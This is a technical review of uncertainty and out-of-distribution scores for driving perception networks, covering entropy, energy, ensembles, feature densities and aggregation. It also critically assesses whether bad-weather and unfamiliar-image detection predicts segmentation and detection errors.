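Suppose a network gives a pixel probabilities of 0.7 for road, 0.2 for car and 0.1 for person. The confidence is 0.7. The three terms of the entropy are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely, at 1.10 for three classes and 2.94 for the 19 classes of Cityscapes. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the confidence would be the same but the entropy would be only 0.61, because the probability would be split between two classes instead of three.

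Both scores depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 5.00, 3.75 and 3.05 give the probabilities in the example, and so do logits of 1.00, −0.25 and −0.95, which are all lower by 4. The energy score keeps the overall level that softmax removes. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E = −T ln Σ_k e^(f_k / T)

where T is a constant, normally 1. The energy is −5.36 for the higher logits and −1.36 for the lower ones. Higher energy is supposed to mean a less familiar input. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images, one from the network's own kind of data and one from a different dataset. The confidences were almost the same, at 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

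Energy is closely related to the top logit, since −E = f_max − ln p_max when T is 1. In the example, −E is 5.00 + 0.36 = 5.36. When the network is confident, the second term is close to zero, so energy ranks images much as Max-Logit does. Yang and colleagues found Max-Logit better than confidence for detecting new classes but worse for detecting errors. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers energy on familiar data. However, the usual training loss depends only on differences between logits, so raising or lowering all of them equally changes the energy but not the loss. Trained networks therefore tend to give familiar data lower energy, but the loss does not guarantee this.

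All these scores take almost no extra computation, because the network has already computed the logits. They work best when the image is ambiguous between known classes. They are less dependable on unfamiliar images, because softmax divides 100% of the probability among the known classes even if none of them fits. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that the entropy for the same unfamiliar input can range from low to high across networks trained on the same data.

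### Repeated predictions

Developers can check whether a prediction is an accident of training by making it several times with slightly different networks. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on while the network is in use, so running the same image T times gives T different predictions. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points.

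The calculation is the same for both methods. Averaging the T sets of probabilities gives p̄, and its entropy is the predictive entropy. Mutual information measures the part of it that comes from disagreement:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

If ten predictions for the pixel above each assign 0.7 to road, 0.2 to car and 0.1 to person, the predictive entropy and the average of the separate entropies are both 0.80, so the mutual information is 0. If instead seven predictions put all their probability on road, two on car and one on person, the averaged probabilities and the predictive entropy stay the same, but each separate entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.80. In theory, the uncertainty is aleatoric in the first case and epistemic in the second, though Jaeger and colleagues' experiments cast doubt on whether the two can be separated this cleanly.

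Comparing repeated predictions also misses errors that they all share. Ensemble members trained only on images with bright skies may all label a black sky as a building, so the mutual information is low despite the error. With dropout, the amount of disagreement also depends on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses. *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* (2024) tests both 20% and 50%.

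The main drawback of dropout passes and ensembles is the computing time and memory they need. Mukhoti, van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation*, timed one segmentation network at 275 milliseconds per image, five dropout passes at 1,577 and an ensemble of three at 876. They put the limit for real-time use at around 200 milliseconds, which even the plain network exceeded. However, they had not tuned any of the methods for speed. Other papers use more than five passes. *A Comparative Study* uses ten, and Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, use 100 for their comparison and consider dropout unsuitable for a car's limited computing power. An ensemble also has to keep every network in memory.

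A sub-ensemble needs less computation than a full ensemble because its members share one encoder, which runs once per image. Only the final parts of the network are separate, and *A Comparative Study on Multi-task Uncertainty Quantification in Semantic Segmentation* uses ten of them. Each batch of training images updates only one of these parts, so that they develop differently. Because all the predictions start from the same features, they cannot differ over anything the encoder has left out.

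### Distances and densities among features

Scores based on features ask how close an image's feature vector is to those of the training images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022), the calculation has four steps:

1. Run all training images through the encoder, scale each feature vector to length 1 and store it.
2. Do the same with the new image.
3. Calculate the distance from the new vector to every stored one and sort the distances.
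4. Use the k-th smallest distance as the score.

Using the k-th nearest neighbour instead of the closest makes the score less dependent on a single odd training image. Because all the vectors have length 1, the distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are 60 degrees apart and 2 when they are opposite.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the operating threshold from the reference images alone. It calculates the same distance for each reference image and picks the value that a chosen share of these images exceeds. With 1,000 reference images and a share of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance. This method needs no unusual images, but it fixes only the rate of alarms on familiar ones. It doesn't show how many errors the alarm will catch.

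For segmentation, developers can compare whole images or places within them. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, average the feature grid over its height and width to get one vector per image, and base the score on the distance to that vector's 50th nearest neighbour. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead gives every place in the grid its own score, the average distance to its k nearest reference features. This shows where the unfamiliar region is but can take a lot of computation. A grid of 128 by 256 places and a library of 100,000 reference features would require 3.3 billion distances per image.

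It takes less computation to compare the new image with the average of the training features. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, describe two versions based on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. One averages the similarity to all n training images, and the other takes the similarity to their mean vector, so the computation per new image doesn't grow with n. If all training vectors have the same length, the two scores differ only by a constant factor and rank images identically. With both versions, if the training set consists of motorways and narrow old towns, the mean lies somewhere between them, and an image that resembles neither can score as more typical than images of either kind.

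A Gaussian mixture describes the training features with several bell-shaped clusters. The density at a feature vector z is

p(z) = Σ_c π_c · N(z | μ_c, Σ_c)

where π_c is the weight of cluster c, μ_c its centre and Σ_c its covariance, which records how widely the features spread and how they vary together. Low density means unfamiliar. In their segmentation paper, Mukhoti and colleagues use one cluster per class and the same clusters for every pixel, so the system has to store only one mean and one covariance matrix per class. Computing the density along with the segmentation took 264 milliseconds, about the same as the plain network.

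The Mahalanobis distance uses a single cluster:

d = √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

With one feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 has a distance of 3. With several features, the distance also accounts for their covariance, so it can detect values that are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. Nitsch and colleagues apply it to the logits and measure the distance to the cluster of the predicted class. Their score therefore depends partly on which class the network predicts, while a mixture density sums over all clusters regardless of the prediction.

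Real features may not form bell-shaped clusters, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* gives this as its reason for avoiding them. Normalizing flows offer another way around the problem. A flow is a network g that learns to transform the training features reversibly until they follow a standard bell curve. The density of a feature vector is then

p(z) = N(g(z) | 0, I) · |det J(z)|

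The determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around z. In the example with one feature, g would subtract 10 and divide by 2, so the value 16 becomes 3. The standard bell curve has a height of 0.0044 there, and multiplying by the determinant, ½, gives a density of 0.0022. At the mean, the density is 0.20.

To keep the determinant easy to calculate, Keser and colleagues use a flow whose layers split the features into two parts, x₁ and x₂. Each layer leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are small networks. Because x₁ is unchanged, the step can be inverted, and the logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the values of s. A flow can fit more complicated distributions than a mixture, but it adds another network to train and run. Nitsch and colleagues note that flows need too much memory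 for large inputs, which is why researchers apply them to short feature vectors rather than whole images.

### Feature collapse

All of these distances and densities work only if unfamiliar images have unfamiliar features, which training does not ensure. Training can cause feature collapse, in which the network discards information that would reveal a shift because it doesn't need that information to tell the classes apart. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) explains that an ordinary network can map two very different images to almost the same point. An image far from the training data may therefore have features close to those of the training data.

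If two numbers describe an image, edge sharpness and amount of snow, and a network trained in summer uses only sharpness, then a summer street (0.8, 0) and a snowy one (0.8, 1) both get the feature 0.8. No score computed from that feature can distinguish them, whether it uses a distance, a mixture model or a flow. Accuracy does not reveal this problem, which is called feature collapse. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives an example of networks that have the same test performance, though only some have collapsed features.

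Most remedies try to preserve distances. They require constants K₁ and K₂, both above zero, such that for any two images x and y

K₁ · ‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K₂ · ‖x − y‖

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit keeps tiny changes in the image from causing large changes in the features. Residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it, can satisfy both limits. If the distance between any two outputs of g is at most L times the distance between their inputs, and L is below 1, then the layer multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. With L = 0.5, the layer's outputs stay at least half as far apart as its inputs.

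Developers limit L by spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch an input. Other parts of the network can still break the limit. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) found that batch normalization, a standard step that rescales features, can stretch distances up to about twelvefold, and therefore applies the limit to that step too. Researchers often allow L to exceed 1 because this works better in practice, but the mathematical guarantee then no longer holds.

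In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection, that distance between pixel values is not a meaningful measure for images. Shifting a whole street scene sideways by a few pixels can change the pixel values more than removing a distant pedestrian. A network that preserves these distances may still capture very little of what matters for driving.

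Another remedy is to add a part to the network during training that rebuilds the image from its features, so that the features retain more information. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that features irrelevant to the task could still collapse completely, but that residual connections helped. It also suggests that if irrelevant features are kept, the network may learn chance associations between them and the classes.

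Collapse can be harmless when the feature score is used to warn of errors. If a network computes the same features for a dim street as for a bright one, the lack of a warning may be correct, because developers want the network to be robust to changes in brightness. Collapse is dangerous when the discarded information separates two things that need different labels, such as a person in a dark coat and a shadow. The prediction is then wrong, and the feature score doesn't flag the error.

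### Reconstruction error and gradient size

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from it. Developers train it on the same kind of images as the perception network, with the aim of making the copy as close as possible to the original. The score for an image with N pixel values x_i and copies x̂_i is the reconstruction error

R = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)²

An autoencoder trained on clear streets is expected to copy unfamiliar scenes badly, so the error in its copy can serve as a novelty score. But the error also depends on how much detail the image contains, and fog removes detail. If the copy loses only fine texture, and fog reduces contrast to 37% everywhere, the squared error from that texture falls to 14% of its value in clear weather. A foggy street could then have a lower score than a clear one. The method requires running an extra network on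 every image, but it doesn't need the perception network.

Gradient scores use the gradient of the loss, which in training shows how far and in which direction each weight should change to improve the prediction. Familiar images with correct labels produce small gradients in a well-trained network because the predictions need little correction. There is no label while driving, so a gradient score needs a substitute label, and the choice of substitute determines what a large gradient means.

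For the last layer, the gradient has a simple form. The weight that links feature z_m to class k has the gradient (p_k − y_k) · z_m, where y_k is the stand-in label. The sum of the absolute gradients is therefore

Σ_k |p_k − y_k| × Σ_m |z_m|

When the label is the predicted class, the first factor is always twice the gap between the confidence and 1. It is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 for the pixel with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.04 for a pixel with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so a large gradient indicates uncertainty. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, instead use a label that gives every class the same share. The order then reverses, with 0.73 for the uncertain pixel and 1.29 for the confident one, so their method, GradNorm, treats a small gradient as the warning sign. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy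 Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), which estimates accuracy on unlabelled images, generates labels differently and treats a large gradient as the warning sign.

Maag and Riedlinger (2023), in *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, calculate such a score for every pixel. They also try a label that gives every class an equal share, but expect large values on unfamiliar objects, the opposite of GradNorm. Their printed formula helps explain the difference, because it uses p_k · (1 − y_k) where the standard gradient has p_k − y_k. With the equal-share label and their preferred measure of gradient size, this formula gives higher values when the probabilities are spread out.

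The formula adds little computing time because it uses only numbers the network has already computed. Maag and Riedlinger measured 3.05 seconds per image with their gradient scores and 3.02 without, compared with 7.52 seconds for 25 dropout passes. Like confidence, the score can miss a wrong prediction when the network is very certain, because p_k − y_k is then close to zero for the predicted class. The score also depends on the size of the features, so it doesn't measure only uncertainty.

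### From pixel scores to one image score

A system that has to decide whether to slow down usually needs one score per image, so the pixel scores must be combined. *ValUES* (2024) treats this aggregation as a separate component of an uncertainty method, alongside the prediction model and the pixel score. The usual choice is to average the scores over all pixels.

Averaging uncertainty over all pixels can hide a small region of high uncertainty. Suppose an image has two million pixels, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. If uncertainty rises to 1.0 in the 2,000 pixels (0.1% of the image) that show a distant pedestrian, the mean rises only from 0.100 to 0.101. A meaningless rise of 0.0009 in every pixel would change the mean by the same amount. *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) describes several alternatives to the mean. The table applies some of them to the same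 image, assuming that the pedestrian fits inside one patch.

| Image score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| Mean of the most uncertain 1% | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Highest mean in any patch of 100 × 100 pixels | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Mean of all pixels above 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |

The alternatives, the mean of the top 1% and the patch score, respond much more strongly, but each has a weakness. Cropping away half of the image without removing any of the pedestrian raises the mean of the top 1% from 0.19 to 0.28, even though the pedestrian is no harder to recognise. The patch score depends on whether the patch is about the same size as the problem area.

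The mean uncertainty of pixels above a threshold can fall as overall uncertainty rises. If fog raises the uncertainty of another 198,000 pixels from 0.45 to 0.55, they pass the threshold of 0.5 and lower the score from 1.00 to about 0.55. Guarino and colleagues identify this as a general defect of the method.

Averaging separately for each predicted class gives small objects more weight. If the network labels the 2,000 pixels as person and there is nobody else in the image, the average for that class is 1.0. The method helps least when the network misses the pedestrian and labels those pixels as road, because they are then averaged with perhaps 700,000 other road pixels and raise the road average only from 0.100 to 0.103.

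Even in a correctly labelled image, uncertainty is usually high along the edges of objects. A crowded street has more edges than an empty one, so its mean uncertainty can be higher even with no more errors, while fog can lower the mean by hiding distant objects and their edges. Guarino and colleagues propose scores that measure what share of the uncertainty lies in clusters or along edges. They also fit a Gaussian mixture to the values of several image scores on ordinary images, then flag a new image if its combination of scores is improbable. This turns an uncertainty score back into a kind of novelty score, because an image with unusually low uncertainty can be flagged too.

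Feature scores have the same problem if the features are averaged before scoring. Schmidt and colleagues average the feature grid into one vector, so a small unfamiliar region hardly changes it. This is suitable for detecting fog or darkness, which affect the whole image, but not a single person who has become hard to see.

### Which scores depend on the prediction

| Score | Computed from | Depends on the prediction? | Extra work per image |
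|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, entropy | Class probabilities | Yes | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | Yes, mainly the top logit | Almost none |
| Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles | Several predictions | Yes | Repeated passes or several networks |
| Gradient size, last layer | Probabilities and features | Yes | About 1% |
| Mahalanobis distance to the predicted class | Logits or features | Partly | Small |
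| Neighbours, mixtures or flows on the perception network's features | Features | No, only on the stage before it | From small to a large search |
| The same methods on another network's features | Features | No | A second network |
| Reconstruction error | The image and its copy | No | A second network |

An error is a mismatch between a prediction and the correct label, so it matters whether a score depends on the prediction. HRNet was much less accurate than DeepLabv2 on the same ACDC night images, but an autoencoder trained on Cityscapes would give each image the same reconstruction error whichever network was used. The same is true of Keser and colleagues' monitor, which takes its features from general-purpose image models. Such a score can track a particular network's errors only to the extent that unfamiliar images are also the ones that network gets wrong.

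Keeping the monitor separate from the perception network also has an advantage. If the network labels a dark figure as road with 99% confidence, every uncertainty score based on that confidence will be low, but a separate monitor may still detect that the scene is unusually dark, though not that the label is wrong.

Scores computed from the perception network's own features reflect what the network extracted from the image but not what it predicted. Postels and colleagues, who also compare several families under increasing darkness and rain, accept that a position in feature space carries some information about whether the prediction is correct. However, they consider features a poor basis for judging correctness because they contain much other information. For example, a pixel on the border between road and pavement may have features that are common in the training data, and therefore a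 high density, even though the network often misclassifies such pixels. An oddly coloured car may have rare features but still be easy to recognise as a car.

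## Does an image that looks unfamiliar produce more errors?

Keser and colleagues measured how reliably novelty scores detect bad weather and foreign streets. They then checked whether segmentation networks do better on images with low novelty scores.

### Picking out bad weather

Keser and colleagues took image features from 19 versions of four networks, without training them further. CLIP was trained to match photographs with captions, DINO and DINOv2 were trained on photographs without labels, and Grounding DINO finds objects described in words.

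They combined each version with five measures of familiarity: the average similarity to all training images, the similarity to their mean, a Gaussian mixture, a normalizing flow and a one-class support vector machine. The last of these draws a boundary around most of the training features and scores a new image by its distance inside or outside that boundary.

The weather test used ACDC's own clear-weather training images as the reference. Keser and colleagues compared clear validation images with validation images from each bad-weather condition, about 100 per condition. FPR95 is the share of bad-weather images classified as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of the clear images are classified as familiar. The table gives FPR95 in percent for some of the combinations.

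| Features and measure | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (larger), flow | 8 | 2 | 35 | 4 |
| Grounding DINO (smaller), flow | 13 | 8 | 34 | 7 |
| CLIP (largest ResNet), one-class SVM | 6 | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| CLIP (largest ResNet), flow | 4 | 23 | 22 | 3 |
| DINOv2 (largest), flow | 46 | 31 | 58 | 28 |
| Lowest of all combinations | 2 | 2 | 14 | 3 |

The bottom row is somewhat optimistic because it shows the best of 95 combinations, chosen after the test. Fog, night and snow are still easy to detect with a suitable combination, but rain is harder. Rain had the highest FPR95 in 14 of the 16 combinations that Keser and colleagues highlight.

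The flow on Grounding DINO's features missed none of the Cityscapes images with simulated raindrops on the lens. Drops distort whole patches of an image, while rain in the air and a wet road change it only slightly. Keser and colleagues say that ACDC's rain images mostly show wet surfaces after rain rather than falling rain, although ACDC's makers chose stretches where the condition was intense.

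ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen in fog, rain and snow but outside it in clear weather, so a score could in principle detect the glass instead of the weather. The glass is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the rain images were also taken through it and were not easy to detect.

Detection also depends on how severe the weather is. The best combination missed 36% of Cityscapes images with light simulated fog and none with dense fog. Keser and colleagues also computed several standard scores from a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. For detecting dense fog, entropy had an AUROC of 0.64 and energy 0.49, compared with 1.00 for the flow on Grounding DINO's features. Entropy and energy could still be good warnings of error, since the network may have segmented many of the foggy streets correctly.

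### Is the most harmful weather the easiest to detect?

The five Cityscapes-trained networks in ACDC's original test did worst at night, then in snow, fog and rain. The flow on the larger Grounding DINO's features detects night most easily, followed by the other three conditions in the same order. On this evidence, conditions with higher novelty scores also seem to produce more errors.

The agreement is fragile, however. With about 100 images per condition, the difference between 2% at night and 8% in fog is about six images. Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, so a few exact matches among 95 combinations would be unsurprising even if detection and harm were unrelated. Night does the most harm, yet it is the hardest condition to detect with the flow on CLIP's features.

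Which conditions cause the most errors also depends on the perception network. REIN, the segmentation network built on a large general-purpose image model, scored higher on ACDC's foggy images than on its clear ones. The Grounding DINO flow flags 92% of the foggy images regardless of which perception network the car uses. Many of these alarms would be useful for a weak network, but most would interrupt REIN when it was working properly.

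For object detection, the two orders differ. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured how much accuracy several detectors lose in each condition relative to clear weather. DETR, a transformer-based detector, lost 63% at night, 35% in rain and 24% in snow, but changed little in fog. Two YOLO detectors lost 24% to 29% in rain and about 24% in snow, with no measurable loss in fog.

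| Condition | Missed by Grounding DINO flow | Missed by CLIP flow | Harm to segmentation | Loss for DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2% | 23% | Worst | 63% |
| Snow | 4% | 3% | Second | 24% |
| Fog | 8% | 4% | Third | Little |
| Rain | 35% | 22% | Least | 35% |

A novelty alarm would therefore go off in fog, where these detectors lose almost no accuracy, and miss up to a third of the rain images, where they lose a quarter or more of their accuracy. The foggy test images may show easier streets, which could hide a loss caused by fog. The loss in rain is harder to attribute to differences between the streets.

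### Filtering Indian street images

Keser and colleagues compared their scores with segmentation errors on the Indian Driving Dataset, not on ACDC. The Indian images show city, country and motorway traffic, while the reference images come from Cityscapes, recorded mostly in Germany. The two datasets are easy to tell apart. With a flow, the highlighted versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO all had an FPR95 of zero, so no Indian image passed as familiar. Only DINO did worse, at 7% and 26% for its two versions.

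An alarm set at that threshold would go off on every Indian image, whether or not the network had segmented it correctly. To test whether the score could still distinguish between Indian images in a useful way, Keser and colleagues ranked them with the Grounding DINO flow. They kept the 75%, 50% or 25% most similar to Cityscapes and, on each subset, measured the mIoU of three DeepLabv3+ networks that had different encoders but were all trained on Cityscapes.

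| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6 | 45.9 | 34.2 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 | 46.8 | 35.4 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 | 50.5 | 38.4 |

The mIoU rises at every step for all three networks, so the ranking contains some information about error. The score doesn't depend on the perception network, so the filter keeps the same images for all three. The less familiar images must therefore be harder in some way that affects every network.

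But the gain is small, at most 5.8 points when the system discards three quarters of its images. Strong networks trained on Cityscapes score close to 80% on Cityscapes itself, so even the Indian images that look most like German ones remain much harder.

The figures also give a rough estimate for each quarter of the images, if mIoU is treated as a plain average over images, which it isn't quite. For ResNet-50, the most familiar quarter scores about 49%, the next 44%, and the two least familiar quarters 40% each, so accuracy barely falls within the less familiar half. For the other two networks, it declines slowly there.

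Part of the gain may occur without better predictions, because intersection over union depends on how common a class is. Suppose a network finds 60% of the pixels of a class and wrongly gives the same label to 1% of all other pixels. If the class covers 100 of 10,000 pixels, the network finds 60 of them and adds 99 wrong ones, for an intersection over union of 60/199, or 30%. If the class covers 200 pixels, the same error rates give 120/298, or 40%. A filter that happens to keep images with more of the rare classes would raise mIoU in this way.

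Keser and colleagues also report mean accuracy, the share of each class's pixels that the network labels correctly, averaged over classes. How common a class is doesn't affect this measure in the same way. Mean accuracy rose by only 2.4 points for ResNet-50, from 62.8% to 65.2%. For the other two networks it rose by less than 2 points, and it was slightly lower with a quarter of the images than with half. These results fit a changed mix of classes, although a real drop in pixels wrongly assigned to a class would look similar.

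The test would have been easier to interpret with two more comparisons. The first is a best-possible filter, which ranks the images by their actual errors. If that filter reached 52%, the novelty score would be close to ideal, but if it reached 70%, the novelty score would have achieved little of what was possible. The second is a filter based on the network's own confidence, which takes almost no computation. The test also lacks a random filter, but this matters less because a random quarter of a large test set should score about the same as the whole set.

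Keser and colleagues conclude that their method identifies error-prone inputs. Their results support a weaker claim, that unfamiliar Indian images are somewhat harder on average. The researchers also acknowledge a simplifying assumption that a perfect backup driver takes over at once when an image is discarded.

### A definition that leaves errors out

Schmidt and colleagues define a difficult driving image, or corner case, as a labelled image whose probability under the training data is close to zero, whether or not a network misreads it. Guérin and colleagues take the opposite position, that only wrong predictions should count.

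Schmidt and colleagues prefer to define corner cases by what the training data cover. They object to definitions that rely too heavily on test results, and to older catalogues that list scenes people find difficult. One such catalogue counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW's and Daimler's conditionally automated systems drive only in traffic jams.

Under this definition, fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains foggy images, so developers know what data to collect. But training on a condition doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. An HRNet trained on ACDC's night images still scored 12 points lower at night than in rain, even though night would no longer count as a corner case for it.

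To detect weather shifts, they trained a segmentation network called U3HS on Cityscapes, averaged its features over each image and fitted a Gaussian mixture. The AUROC was 0.999 for ACDC, 0.998 for the Indian images, 0.991 for Cityscapes with simulated rain and 0.845 for Cityscapes with simulated fog. They did not split ACDC by condition. Using the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour instead of the Gaussian mixture gave almost the same results.

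Schmidt and colleagues also tried each network's uncertainty, averaged over all pixels, and it did very badly. For U3HS, the AUROC was 0.30 on ACDC and 0.10 on the Indian images, so the Indian image had the lower uncertainty in nine out of ten comparisons. They blame poor calibration and the averaging, which discards where in the image the uncertainty lies.

Their only comparison with segmentation accuracy uses three densities of simulated fog. P2F, like U3HS, is a segmentation network that can flag unknown objects.

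| Fog density β | AUROC for detecting the fog | mIoU of P2F | mIoU of U3HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.68 | 75.8 | 58.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 73.6 | 56.2 |
| 0.02 | 0.985 | 68.5 | 51.9 |

Denser fog is easier to detect and does more harm. Schmidt and colleagues report correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between FPR95 and the two networks' mIoU, and argue that fog the monitor misses is mostly harmless. But with only three points, a correlation of at least 0.97 in either direction would arise by chance about one time in six. Fog density also affects both measures by design, so the correlations don't show which foggy images the networks misread.

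Another of their experiments was less encouraging. They added the same fog to Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles on the road, and tested whether the networks could still pick out the obstacles. In clear air, U3HS raised false alarms on 26% of ordinary pixels when set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. In the lightest fog, this rose to 45%. The network's performance fell most sharply at this density, yet the monitor's AUROC for detecting the fog was only 0.61, which is close to guessing.

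Fog hardly affected P2F. Its false-alarm rate stayed between 15% and 18% at every density, and its average precision rose slightly, from 66.6% to 69.6%. A fog alarm that is too weak for U3HS would therefore be unnecessary for P2F.

When Schmidt and colleagues covered part of an image with a white box to simulate a sensor fault, the monitor's detection improved steadily with the size of the box. They left out boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image because the monitor did not detect them reliably. In a Cityscapes image, 0.7% is a square of about 120 by 120 pixels, which is large enough to hide a distant pedestrian.

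### When the camera identifies the dataset

The near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 for ACDC may not reflect weather alone, because the familiar images came from Cityscapes and the unfamiliar ones from ACDC, and the two groups differ in many other ways. Each lens and sensor has its own blur, noise and colours. Camera height changes where the horizon appears, and part of the car's bonnet may be visible. Compression also leaves traces, such as the faint grid that JPEG can produce by processing an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels.

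Suppose two teams film the same street on the same sunny afternoon. One stores the images at full size, with random noise of about four brightness levels. The other shrinks them by averaging every four pixels into one, which halves the noise. A score that measures only noise could separate the two datasets perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. If the second team had filmed in fog, a researcher could easily mistake the same AUROC for fog detection.

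Schmidt and colleagues' results point to this shortcut. They included A2D2, a driving dataset that Audi recorded in southern Germany, as an example of a minor shift. The AUROC for detecting its images was 0.999, the same as for ACDC's night, snow, rain and fog images together. Fog simulated on Cityscapes photographs, which keeps the camera the same, was much harder to detect. They suggest that the real datasets were slightly easier to detect than simulated rain because they used different camera sensors.

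A simple control would be to run the monitor on ACDC's clear-weather images. If it flagged those as often as the bad-weather ones, the weather would not explain the flags. Schmidt and colleagues report no such control. Keser and colleagues avoid most of this problem on ACDC by using its clear images as the reference. Even their best combination missed 14% of the rain images in that test. Their perfect separation of Indian from German streets could still reflect other differences between the datasets. This is less of a concern for the ranking within the Indian images, which doesn't compare one dataset with another.

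Simple image statistics can be enough to identify a dataset. In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems*, Kees, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) described each image by 12 properties, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the share of overexposed pixels, none of which describes what is on the road. They fitted a flow to these properties on BDD100K. Images from the CARLA simulator had almost no overlap with BDD100K's, and some real images from a European dataset also stood out.

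Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, also warn that novelty methods often respond to the identity of the dataset instead of the quality of the image. A clean photograph of a new place may then set off the alarm while a damaged photograph of a familiar one passes. Their remedy is to train the monitor on damage directly:

1. Take two different photographs and damage them in the same way, for example with the same blur and noise.
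2. Train a small extra network, which reads the detector's features, to give these two photographs similar outputs, and to give differently damaged photographs different ones.
3. Average the outputs for clean photographs to get a reference point.
4. Score a new image by its distance from that point.

Because the paired photographs share only their damage, the monitor learns to ignore the scene. On ordinary photographs with artificial damage, its AUROC rose from 0.89 at the mildest level to 0.97 at the strongest. On five other datasets, it scored between 0.83 and 0.95 at the mildest level without retraining.

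Real bad weather was harder to detect. On Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded in bad weather, the AUROC was 0.69 for heavy snow, 0.77 for dense fog and 0.79 for heavy rain. Adding simulated weather to the training data raised these to 0.72, 0.82 and 0.87. Becker and colleagues drew both the normal and the bad-weather images from the same dataset, so these figures are probably a better guide than 0.999 to how well detection would work in a car.

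### Novelty and error in single images

Even a monitor that responds only to image damage can miss errors. Becker and colleagues say their score doesn't estimate whether a prediction is correct. Some damaged images remain easy to read, and detectors also fail on clean ones. Becker and colleagues report the detectors' accuracy at each level of damage but don't test whether the score identifies which individual images the detectors get wrong.

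Kees and colleagues come closer to answering this. They trained two detectors to find pedestrians in BDD100K and calculated precision and recall for each image. With YOLOv11 at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.7, recall tended to fall as images became less familiar in the 12 image properties. Precision stayed high, so the detector was usually right when it reported a pedestrian in an unfamiliar image, but it missed more pedestrians. They don't give a correlation coefficient, so the strength of the link is hard to judge.

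This is direct evidence that errors can be more common on unfamiliar images within a single dataset, where a change of dataset cannot explain the link. BDD100K also contains many night images, so the score was not simply separating night from day. The link may still come from a few obvious causes, such as very dark images, in which case a simple brightness measure might work as well as the flow.

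Kees and colleagues used the score to adjust the detector's threshold:

threshold = ½ · tanh(0.15 · (L − 33)) + ½, up to a maximum of 0.7

Here L is the logarithm of the density that the flow assigns to the image's properties, so L is higher for more familiar images. An image with L = 33, roughly the median for the training images, gets a threshold of 0.5. At L = 23 the threshold drops to 0.05, and the system accepts almost every box the detector proposes.

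| | Fixed threshold | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11, average recall per image | 42.8% | 47.4% |
| YOLOv11, average precision per image | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| DETR, average recall per image | 60.5% | 62.7% |
| DETR, average precision per image | 36.6% | 34.9% |

For YOLOv11, recall improved on 377 images and precision fell on 25. Kees and colleagues present this as a gain from knowing the image quality, but lowering a threshold never lowers recall, whatever the reason for lowering it. Their formula gives about half of ordinary images a threshold below 0.5. YOLOv11's precision of 99.6% suggests that the starting threshold of 0.7 was very strict. A fixed threshold of 0.5 for every image might have found as many pedestrians with a similar loss of precision, but they did not test one.

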